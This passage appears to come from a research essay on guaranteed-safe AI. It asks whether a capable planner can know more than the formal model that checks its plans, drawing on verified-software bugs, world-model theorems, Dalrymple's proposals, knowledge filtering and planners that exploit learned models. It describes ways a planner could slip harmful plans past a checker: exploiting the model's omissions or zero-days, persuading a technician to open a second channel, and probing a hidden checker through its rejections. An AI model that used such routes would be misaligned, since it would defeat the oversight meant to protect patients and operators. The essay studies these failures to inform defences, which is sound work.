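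The logical definition served as a model of the compiled program, and the two differed in a case that nobody had thought to compare. The false proof used an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists that option among a proof's assumptions, where users can check for it.

Both kernel bugs from July 2026, by contrast, were in the trusted core, and the people who exposed each one had help from AI. Fonseca and colleagues found no bug in a verifier's core, but they weren't looking there. Reports like these come from people who set out to find flaws and chose where to search, so they can't show how flaws are distributed overall. Still, the kernel bugs show that a long record of use does not guarantee a sound core.

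Models that learn from data instead of proofs have gaps too. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two models that predict a computer's text output. When the output depended on facts the models lacked, one predicted it correctly only 41% of the time and the other only 9%.

### Errors at the edge of the model

Most of the errors in these cases lay at a model's boundary, where it met something its builders had simplified, assumed or translated from an informal description. Someone who knows the field can guess where such errors are likely before finding any. A programmer would look first at code that reads outside input and at what happens when memory runs out, and a circuit designer would consider temperature and the power supply. A doctor checking a drug model might start with the kinds of patient that clinical trials usually exclude.

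A guess of this kind can be a strong signal, in the same sense as the flagged drug pairs. HACL*'s 1,800 lines of unproved code make up about 1.3% of the combined code. If half of all the bugs were there, a search confined to those lines would find about 38 times as many bugs per line as a search spread evenly over the whole library. A planner could have this advantage over a checking model without knowing of any specific error in the model.

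The people who build the model can make the same guess. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests aimed only at the assumptions and interfaces, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. One of the three missed bugs was the crash from lack of stack memory. Tests like these work best for boundaries engineers already know about, and nobody running the oscillator experiment had listed the PCs across the room as part of the circuit.

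None of these cases combines a capable planner, a formal checking model and a conflict of goals. The evolved circuits did not have to pass a check, and the testers and AI agents that found flaws in verified software were looking for them. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture comes closest, since a person working with AI deliberately got an invalid proof past a real checker. But Kumar published the result, which led to a fix within days, and an error in this piece of mathematics could do no harm.

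## Whether capable planners must know more than the model that checks them

If developers could build useful planners that knew no more than the checking model, they could largely prevent those planners from picking out its errors. They probably can't usually do this, because success at difficult tasks seems to require an accurate picture of the world, while a checking model has to meet requirements that tend to make it less accurate.

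### What success requires a planner to learn

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must learn how its world works. This isn't obvious, because a thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of the weather, and many AI agents learn to act from rewards alone, without a built-in model of their surroundings.

Their agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score that depends on both. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at a new value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must decide well without practice. Its regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, the agent's decisions determine a complete causal model of everything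 that influences its score. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average.

The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a drug scores +1 if the patient has an infection and −1 if not, and giving nothing scores 0. An observer wants to learn the share p of patients that a doctor believes are infected. The observer tells the doctor that a random fraction q of the patients have already been cured. The drug's expected score is now 2(1 − q)p − 1, so a perfect doctor stops prescribing it once (1 − q)p falls below one half. If the doctor stops at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. A doctor whose regret can reach 0.05 might stop slightly too early or too late, so the observer could only place p between 0.76 and 0.84.

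Richens and Everitt show that the same holds in general. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects the score. This assumption suits a system that labels images or diagnoses patients, but not a planner, whose plans are meant to change the environment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do change it, and a later theorem covers such decisions in a different setting.

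Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state in full, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Its goals consist of up to n steps in order, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, an observer can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

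|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To get the estimate, the observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The agent has to try the action many times, and its first move commits it to betting either that the action will lead to the chosen state at most k times or that it will do so more than k times. A good agent picks the likelier bet. The observer varies k and uses the point where the agent's choice switches to estimate roughly how often the action leads to that state.

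When the true probability P is 0.5 and goals have 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth for a perfect agent and within 0.14 for an agent with half the best possible success rate. Longer goals can make this error bound arbitrarily small, even for an agent that usually fails. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not learn these probabilities.

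The bound is much less informative about rare events. With P = 0.001 and 51-step goals, it allows an error of 0.006 even for a perfect agent, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. The allowed error falls to 0.001 only when goals are about 2,000 steps long. Many of the outcomes that a safety specification forbids are rare, and the theorem does not require a planner to know much about them unless its goals are very long. (A planner may of course know more than the theorem requires.)

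Real agents seldom meet a standard that applies to every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, and all of them failed completely at certain goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with longer goals at about the rate in the formula. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the result that requires only good average performance and also covers agents that see just part of their environment. If such an agent's memory does not distinguish two histories that call for confident but opposite predictions, the agent must do badly after at least one of them.

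*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the full state. However, the goals in this proof concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden state. For example, a planner rewarded for a laboratory reading has to learn what affects the reading, which may not be the same as what affects the patient.

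### Whether the required knowledge bears on safety

These theorems concern the causes of the agent's success. They don't show that it must learn about anything that makes no difference to its goals, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind could. A planner might therefore be excellent at its task but ignorant of the harm that the safety specification forbids.

A planner can cause harm without understanding it. The planner that pursued a blood marker put patients at risk without needing to know anything about kidneys. The theorems suggest that a capable planner will learn about causes of harm that also help it succeed, but they don't show that it must understand harm.

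A general-purpose planner is likely to know more than the model that checks it, because people give it many kinds of task, including some about kidneys. Deliberately restricting what the planner learns is one possible way to avoid this, but it has its own drawbacks.

None of the theorems compares the planner's knowledge with the checking model's. A planner that understands the world very well has no advantage over a checking model that understands it equally well. Anyone arguing that the advantage is unavoidable therefore also has to explain why the checking model would understand the world less well.

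### What holds the checking model back

An earlier version of ARIA's programme thesis, written by Dalrymple, says that teams of people must audit the models, because every guarantee depends on them. It also says that the modelling language must be one that people can understand and formal methods can handle. These requirements don't apply to the planner.

Developers can't simply use a copy of the planner as the checking model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Joar Skalse has suggested training a separate network to predict only the quantities that the specification mentions. Such a network might keep up with the planner, but he concedes that people may not trust it much because they couldn't interpret it.

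Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a more abstract description of the world can make specifications easier to write and proofs easier to find, but can also make predictions less accurate. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They write that in some cases there may be "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy". Their proposal to list a range of possible human behaviour keeps the model readable, but many good plans may fail the check as a result.

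The trade-off isn't universal, since Newton's laws fit on a page and predict the motions of the planets very well. The trade-off matters most where outcomes depend on many particular facts, as in medicine. In his thesis, Dalrymple expects AI assistants to help experts write such models, which should make larger ones possible, but people would still have to audit them. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need a full working year to read a million lines once, and would probably forget the early parts before finishing.

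Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as the most worrying scenarios assume, then models accurate enough to check those plans are also possible. This is their answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports part of the argument, since it shows that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain an accurate model. But that model may exist only inside a network that nobody can read, and the argument doesn't show whether people can get it into a form they can audit. Richens and colleagues propose extracting it from the agent, and consider it reasonable to expect that agents' abilities will otherwise outpace people's models.

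### Whether a model of software needs every unknown flaw

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, gave an example of this problem in an online discussion of Dalrymple's plans. Suppose he wants a guarantee that an AI's actions will not tamper with a screen that shows which program is running on his computer. An AI could tamper with it by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Roger asked whether the formal model would have to contain every zero-day. If the solution was instead to verify all the hardware and software, he asked whether verified computers would cost about as much as ordinary ones.

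Another participant suggested that the check could reject any action the model could not confidently clear. Roger agreed that this made the task easier. The verifier would only have to prove that a particular action was very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer had no flaws. He said he would still be surprised to see even this simple guarantee soon for an AI doing useful work.

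A narrow specification can still need a large model. The specification in Roger's example mentions only one screen, but what appears on that screen depends on the operating system, the graphics software and the hardware, and a flaw in any of them could let the AI change what it shows.

Roger's planner was hypothetical, but AI systems now find and use flaws of this kind. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. The model also combined several flaws into a single attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on its predecessors in the institute's tests, most clearly in multi-step simulated attacks.

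Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compiled the public evidence and found a clear gain in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain. Reports of new flaws had risen sharply, but so had spending on the search, so nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to a better model.

Finding a flaw that the checking model omits gives the planner a knowledge advantage, and exploiting the flaw turns that advantage into a plan. Epoch AI's evidence is weaker on finding flaws, which matters most for Roger's question. Epoch AI is unsure whether more flaws came to light because of skill or heavy spending, but a flaw found either way is equally absent from the checking model. The model's builders can pay to use the same AI systems and add the flaws they find, but their task is harder because they need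 to find every flaw that a permitted plan could use, while the planner needs only one.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described early users' experience in May and stressed how much the models relied on people to direct them and confirm their findings. Later models are considerably stronger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests from September on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. With each new release, builders would have less reason to leave unknown flaws out of a checking model because they are too difficult to find.

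Software is also where the builders have the best chance of catching up, because they can read the code. Roger called computer systems "easy mode" and said he would not know how to begin guaranteeing that an AI's words did not manipulate people.

### How much of the world a specification involves

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks the difficulty is general. In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, he argued that a model able to tell safe code from code containing a zero-day would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks. Skalse replied that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, and only for the outputs the AI might produce. Greenblatt answered that this may be no easier than predicting the whole world, because anything could affect those variables. He compared it to building a text predictor that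 only has to work on scientific papers in lower-case letters, which he thought would be as hard as building one for all text.

Skalse gave examples of existing proofs that need no such model. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under certain assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. He thought similar proofs could be possible for rules such as "the AI will never communicate outside this trusted channel".

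These examples work because few things can affect the outcome. An earthquake reaches the bridge as shaking, whatever happens underground, and the engineers have set a limit on the shaking. An attacker on a cryptographic protocol can intercept messages, send its own and do calculations, and the proof covers every attacker with limited computing power, however much it knows about the world. Both proofs rely on a limit on outside influence instead of a prediction. But the limit applies only to the stated problem, so a protocol's proof gives no protection against someone who talks a user into revealing the password.

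The trusted-channel rule shows why the second half of Skalse's reply, about the AI's possible outputs, matters so much. Suppose an AI runs on a computer with a single cable, and the specification forbids it to send information by any other route. If the cable carries only a number between 0 and 100 that sets a valve, the checking model needs to cover the computer's hardware and the ways it might leak signals, but almost no psychology. Skalse is largely right about this case, and Roger's zero-days matter only if they open another route out of the machine. If the cable instead carries free text to a technician, the AI could persuade the technician to plug in a second one. Greenblatt's objection then applies, because a model of the channel has to include a model of the technician, even though the specification is the same.

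The disagreement nearly disappears when the specification is broad. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that ensuring a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, since the harm may depend in complicated ways on many kinds of facts. Investment advice, for example, can be harmful because of a listener's debts, a change in tax law or a fraud that nobody has discovered yet. Skalse likewise conceded that for some complex properties the model would probably have to be "very smart". Restricting the chatbot's outputs helps little, because its purpose is to give advice. A planner that knew about the fraud would have an advantage over almost any model that people could audit.

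They still disagree about how many valuable tasks lie between these extremes. Skalse's main candidate is drug development. He thought AI tools might soon help build a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful, even if the AI designing the drugs knew many things the model left out. One relevant omission can be enough to make such a proof wrong, as with the 500 harmful pairs, though he is right that most of the extra knowledge would be irrelevant. Greenblatt wanted examples of tasks whose results a world model could check but today's tools can't. He could not think of a plausible one that didn't require the model itself to be highly capable.

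### Models of living things

Andrew Dickson, in an online essay on the limits of formal verification, doubted that a sufficiently detailed model of the body will exist soon. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with about two billion atoms, which they chose for its simplicity. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a new virus can take years to appear. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate data about the body's initial state. Experts had already spent millions of hours on such problems, so Dickson did not expect AI systems at the level of human experts to solve them quickly.

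A reader objected that Dickson had chosen an unnecessarily hard version of the task, because checking whether a DNA machine can make certain known pathogens does not require simulating a body. This is fair, and scientists often predict toxicity without following every atom. But their shortcuts are based on past cases, and a new molecule or virus may differ from those cases in a way that matters.

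Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. This approach doesn't extend to the human kidney, which nobody can redesign to make it easier to verify. Omohundro also argued that physicists have a complete account of the basic laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on those laws. Another participant answered that in practice the models at different scales are linked mostly by measurement, and that engineers overbuild their systems to suppress effects they can't model, much as chip designers rely on their design rules.

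Omohundro's aim was narrower than Dickson had supposed. He wanted to secure infrastructure against AI attacks, with software that has no security holes and hardware that leaks no signals. His method suits this aim because people design both the software and the hardware. But proving that a program can resist attack is much easier than proving that it will never harm anything else. Another participant gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug there. The checking model would have to include the server to rule this out.

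Hatfield-Dodds has a more basic objection. He argues that checking plans against a world model hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because people now have to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer objections of this sort by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps because people can look for errors in written assumptions. But they can find only the errors they recognise, and a planner that knows more than they do may recognise others.

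Narrowing the specification can move the problem again, this time from the checking model to the specification itself. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving arbitrary DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what all of human DNA does. A machine that only compares each order with a list of known pathogens avoids this difficulty. Its checking model can be perfect, because it only has to compare sequences, and no planner can predict the result any better. But if a planner knows of a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list and orders it, the machine will make it. The specification allows the sequence, so this would not be a false pass, but it would still endanger the people exposed to it.

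## Keeping the planner ignorant by training it inside the checking model

General-purpose AI systems learn about the world long before anyone asks them to plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft posted in December 2022, David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed instead that people and AI systems build a world model first, and that a planner then learn to act inside it. In a footnote, he calls the model the "sole source of information" for the planner's training. In principle, the planner can't know anything about the world that isn't in the model. Dalrymple now considers the draft largely outdated and points readers to his ARIA thesis, but the idea of limiting what the planner learns doesn't depend on the rest of the draft.

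### How the training would work

In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe steps they worked out in conversation with Dalrymple. Language models write the world model in a formal language, drawing on the scientific literature, and people check it line by line. Dalrymple would discard anything the AI systems had learned that people couldn't understand. The planner is a program like MuZero, a DeepMind system that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model. The planner learns by trial and error inside the finished world model and earns reward when the simulated outcome matches what people asked for. The verifier then tries to prove that the resulting policy meets the specification in that model. If it succeeds, people deploy the policy for a limited time, perhaps a week.

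This training aims for the case in the earlier table in which the planner can see the checking model but has no signal about where that model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to the narrower job of verification, which takes a great deal of expert labour. They would like an AI agent to do most of that work. Their agent interacts only with a theorem prover, can only add proved facts to a library, and trains only on mathematics and computer science. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the outside world, which would limit its ability to seek power. This ignorance hardly hinders the agent, because finding a proof takes no facts about kidneys beyond those already in the model.

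But computer science includes a lot about the outside world. Its literature describes how memory chips fail, how attackers get into networks, and where verified programs tend to have bugs (for example, in the study by Fonseca and colleagues). An agent that had read all of it would know a good deal about the machine running its checker.

Nobody seems to have tested the full scheme. A review posted under Kolly and Segerie's article about two years after it was published expressed regret that nobody had built even a toy version in a video game. A later comment cited an ARIA funding call that mentions such a version. The evidence so far comes from experiments on separate parts of the idea.

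### How outside knowledge gets back in

Kolly and Segerie's account includes "generators", pretrained language models that give the planner its first ideas, which reinforcement learning then refines. They think language models may have to start the training because learning from scratch may not be enough. Their example is Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, which MuZero can't handle well.

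But a language model trained on the medical literature may suggest a drug pair because of something the checking model leaves out. Training inside the checking model would not eliminate that suggestion, since the checking model shows nothing wrong with any of the 500 harmful pairs. If the same language model had also helped to write the checking model, it might even retain information about which facts people had removed. It would then have both kinds of knowledge a planner needs to identify a false pass in advance.

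The mathematics-only agent has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues then outline a training recipe that uses language models to translate published mathematics into formal statements, and they assume that the prover is itself a large language model. Unless developers train that model from scratch on mathematics and computer science alone, it will already have general knowledge.

A planner can also gain knowledge after deployment, because it has to find out what is happening around it. In Kolly and Segerie's account, narrow agents do the individual tasks using cameras and other sensors, while the top-level planner may receive only brief reports of success or failure. Even these reports can reveal errors in the model. If a task has a 99% chance of success according to the model, the chance that three independent attempts all fail is one in a million. If all three do fail, the planner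 has good reason to think that the model is wrong about the task.

A planner trained on many possible versions of the world would probably learn to use evidence about which version it is in, because doing so would improve its score. The verifier can check how the planner would respond to any observation the model allows. If the planner observes something the model rules out, the proof doesn't cover what it does next. Dalrymple's plan allows people to then withdraw the planner, correct the model and start again.

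The task itself may contain hints. Suppose the drug model has a variable for kidney damage, but no pair in the model affects it. A planner that can reason about why the variable was included might guess that some real pairs do. In the discussion under davidad's draft, one reply considered a similar leak in physics, where an AI might infer the real dynamics from a hole in the best available theory. The reply proposed patching such holes and guessed that there were few, because existing data leave most unknown questions in physics undecided. Existing data seem less likely to leave questions undecided in medicine, where the answer may already be in case reports that nobody has put together.

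A planner trained only by reward inside the model has little reason to make guesses of this kind, because they don't increase its reward. A language model is much more likely to make them, because it has learned from human writing how people think when they design things.

### Filtering knowledge out of a language model

If the planner has to include a language model, developers could try removing the unwanted knowledge from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the text. The simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents. A second version sent some of these documents to a small classifier and kept those the classifier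 judged harmless.

The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to questions on the subject one at a time, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material over 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). This is good evidence that a language model can be kept ignorant of a chosen subject, at least at this size, which is small by current standards.

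The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, and the models answered them well when they could read the abstract first. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards held up when a model was both trained further and given the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that a model may learn through online search what its developers kept out of its training. A planner with sensors or a search tool is constantly exposed to this kind of outside information.

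Filters also miss some unwanted text and remove some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted text but removed over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. If those rates applied to a collection of 100 million documents, roughly 70,000 unwanted ones would remain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead, which would discard less harmless text. The same paper notes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, so it is important to get the filter right before training.

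Even a perfect filter might leave enough traces for a model to work out the missing fact. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five tasks. In one, a model was trained on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then say that the unknown city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no single training example revealed this. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) cast doubt on whether models could combine facts from training to reach new ones. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models could use facts from earlier training to explain examples they met later. Models have become much better at reasoning since these experiments, so the early failures are weak evidence that current models would fail.

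Filtering a planner's training data to match a checking model is harder than filtering out information about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject to remove and could list its vocabulary. To keep a planner from knowing more than the checking model, developers would have to remove everything that model omits, including omissions they haven't noticed and so can't list. They would instead have to specify what the planner may learn from, and the safest choice would be the checking model alone, as in Dalrymple's original scheme.

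### Search finds errors without outside knowledge

Even if the planner knows only what the model contains, it can still exploit the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) demonstrated this in *World Models* with a game based on Doom, in which the player must survive monsters' fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. They trained a neural network to imitate the game from 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation.

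In some runs, the player found a way to move that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing. It could also make fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the network's predictions to make such tricks less reliable. The table shows the average number of time steps the player survived at each noise setting.

| Noise setting | Inside the learned game | In the real game |
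|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest noise setting, the player was almost perfect inside the learned game but slightly worse in the real game than random play, which lasted 210 steps. More noise made the learned game harder but taught the player skills that carried over to the real one. Beyond a certain point, adding noise only made learning harder. Finding the best setting required testing the players in the real game, which a check before deployment is supposed to make unnecessary.

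*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in reality but scores worse in the model. The paper proves that if the planner can vary its policy continuously, any model that orders policies differently from reality is exploitable, except for models that give every policy the same score. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the model will put some of those in the wrong order too.

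The reversals may be too small to matter. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within δ of the true ones. If the planner looks about H steps ahead and the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, their true values differ by at most roughly H²δ. With δ = 0.001, that is 0.1 points out of a possible 10 for a planner looking 10 steps ahead, and 10 points out of 100 for one looking 100 steps ahead. But δ is the largest error for any state and action, so a model that is completely wrong about a single drug pair has δ = 1, and the bound is then uninformative for a planner looking much more than one step ahead.

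The theorem shows that bad choices exist, but it doesn't show that a planner will find them. Tian and colleagues measured how often one does find them, using published world models that predict what a camera will see. Their planner tried 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predictions, generated new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. In Wall, a task that involves getting through a door into another room, the plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% when the search was extended to 60.

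In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, so long searches are often harmless. But the model's predicted score gives no warning of these failures. On Wall, it was about as good as chance at distinguishing failed plans from working ones, because some position labels in the training data didn't match the pictures.

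### Training the model on the errors a planner finds

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested a remedy much like Ross and Bagnell's on a planner that adjusts its actions step by step in whatever direction the model predicts will help. They ran its plans in a simulator and retrained the model on what happened. Success rose from 68% to 88% on one task but stayed at 76% and 80% on two others. Training the model on slightly distorted data, with the distortions chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible, needed no simulator and raised success on the three tasks to 98%, 92% and 96%.

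Agrawal and colleagues also found almost no gap between predicted and real results on the PointMaze task when they used a sampling search like the one in the Wall experiment. Tian and colleagues, using the same world model, lost no problems on PointMaze either. But this kind of search went badly wrong in Wall, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, come closest to Dalrymple's training scheme. They trained a neural network to improve plans by rewarding it for good outcomes inside a fixed world model, and used the real environment only to choose which version to keep. The network solved at least 98% of problems in a short navigation task. But when it had to move a cube with a robot arm, it exploited errors in the world model, which predicted successful grasps where the arm actually missed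 the cube. Retraining the world model on these failures helped. In one comparison, it raised success on hard tasks from 66.6% to 84.8%. Sommer and Schilling do not establish when the exploitation would return.

All of this retraining requires somebody to observe the failures. That is easy when a simulated arm misses a cube. For driving, *SAFER* (2026) describes staging likely failures offline and having an expert annotate them. But no one can stage kidney damage from an interaction they don't know about.

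Tian and colleagues found a repair that requires no new failures. They trained a small network to estimate the actions that would lead from one predicted state to the next. The search then penalised plans whose actions didn't match the estimate. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. The repair works when the model's predictions clash with the planned actions, as they often did on Wall. The drug model's mistake is consistent, because it shows no kidney damage for any pair, so this kind of check would not detect it.

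### How accidental exploitation differs from the informed kind

None of these planners knew anything about the world that their models lacked. They found the models' errors by pursuing high predicted scores. An informed planner uses what it knows about the world to choose plans that will actually achieve its goals, so the model's error hides only the harm those plans cause.

This makes accidental exploitation easier to catch. In these experiments the plans failed at the planner's own goal, leaving the agent on the wrong side of the wall or the cube on the table. Anyone watching would know that something was wrong with the model. An informed planner's drug pair would improve the blood marker as promised, and the kidney damage might not show for months. (An accidental failure can still be disastrous if the plan involves a car or a power station.)

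The difference isn't dependable, because a model can be right about the goal and wrong about safety. Suppose the drug model predicts the blood marker perfectly, but 90 of the 100 most effective pairs damage the kidneys and the model catches only 80 of them. A planner looking for the strongest permitted effect will choose among the 20 pairs that pass, half of which are harmful. If it picks a harmful pair, its plan achieves the goal and is a false pass, even though the planner has never learned a fact from outside the model. Keeping the planner ignorant prevents it from telling the harmful pairs from the harmless ones, but it still has an even chance of picking a harmful one.

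### What an ignorant planner cannot use

A planner kept ignorant can cause harm that the missing facts would have prevented. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, and the robot drives into the obstacle. A planner with its own record of the obstacle's position could have stopped, but one that knows only what the model contains has no reason to.

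In the earlier example with flagged pairs, confining the planner to the model would remove its signal and return the risk to the test rate of 0.001, provided its search didn't concentrate the errors. That is ten times the risk from an informed planner that people could trust to avoid harm. But an informed planner that pursues the blood marker is so much more dangerous that people should still prefer the ignorant one unless they are about 99% sure the informed one aims to avoid harm.

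Confinement also makes planners less useful. In robot tests reported in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first camera image and then relied on its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it see a new image after every step raised this to 30%. The gain is small, and the planner did better, at 36%, when it saw only the first image but predicted 30 steps ahead instead of five. Observations matter more when something happens that the model didn't predict. Methods that keep a planner within the region where its model is reliable have a similar drawback. *SAFER* notes that they give up any improvement outside that region.

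Dalrymple accepts part of this loss. He thinks people can do without scientific knowledge they don't understand, because a planner can still find strategies far better than theirs in a world whose rules they know, as programs do in Go. That is true of engineering problems where the model already contains the relevant facts, but in medicine the useful discovery may be a fact the model lacks. A planner that had read the case reports could have told the model's builders about 40 of the 500 harmful pairs, while one that had learned only from their model could not have warned them about any.

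## Hiding the checking model from the planner

A planner needs to know about both the world and the checking model to deliberately choose a bad plan that will pass the check. Developers can't easily remove what the planner has learned from case reports, but they may be able to hide the checking model from it.

Hiding the model from the planner helps most if the model misses very few harmful plans. Suppose a planner with a harmful aim knows of a million harmful plans, and the model catches all but ten. If the planner can read the model, it can look for one of the ten and submit it. If it can't, a plan picked at random from its list has one chance in 100,000 of passing, and each rejection gives people a reason to investigate. Secrecy made little difference in the earlier table because the model there missed half the harmful pairs.

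### How much the answers reveal

The planner can learn about a hidden model from the answers it gets. Let δ be the highest probability of a false pass for any plan fixed before the first answer. This probability is taken over the errors the hidden model might contain, given what the planner knows at the start.

Suppose the planner may submit up to k plans, and people carry out the first one that passes and then stop. As long as the process continues, every answer has been a rejection, so the planner can write its whole list of plans beforehand, in order. People can carry out a false pass only if there is one on the list. Each plan has at most a δ chance of being a false pass, so the risk of carrying one out is at most kδ.

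Now suppose that the planner may ask about k plans before anyone carries one out, and then choose. The answers form a string of k passes and fails, and there are 2ᵏ possible strings. Each string leads to one final plan, so someone could again list every possible final plan beforehand, and the list would have at most 2ᵏ entries. The risk is therefore at most 2ᵏδ. (If the planner makes some choices at random, both arguments hold for each way those choices could turn out, and so they hold on average.)

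If δ = 10⁻⁹ and k = 20, kδ is 2 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 50 million), while 2ᵏδ is about 10⁻³ (one in 1,000). After 30 answers, 2ᵏδ exceeds 1, so that bound no longer guarantees anything.

Whether the real risk comes near the larger bound depends on how much the result for one plan reveals about others. Suppose the model has a single gap, equally likely to be in any of a billion places, and the planner can always devise a harmless plan that passes only if the gap is in a particular half of the places that remain. After 20 results, about 950 places are left, so the planner's final guess has about one chance in 950 of being right. If each result reveals something only about the plan submitted, the planner can do little better than try harmful plans one by one, and the risk stays close to kδ. A real drug model would probably fall between these two cases. If a drug passes at 40 mg and fails at 50 mg, the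 planner learns the model's limit for that drug, and perhaps the approximate limits for related drugs.

People can keep the risk much closer to the smaller bound by stopping the check early. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that the risk depends on the number of possible answer strings, which stays small if one kind of answer is rare. If people shut down the check and investigate after the second rejection, 20 answers can form only 211 strings (one with no rejections, 20 with one and 190 with two). The bound is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

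More detailed answers use up the margin sooner. Two risk scores with 1,000 possible values each can reveal about as much as 20 pass-or-fail answers. Copies of the planner can also pool what they learn, so k has to count every answer any copy receives while the same checking model is in use.

### The same problem with hidden test data

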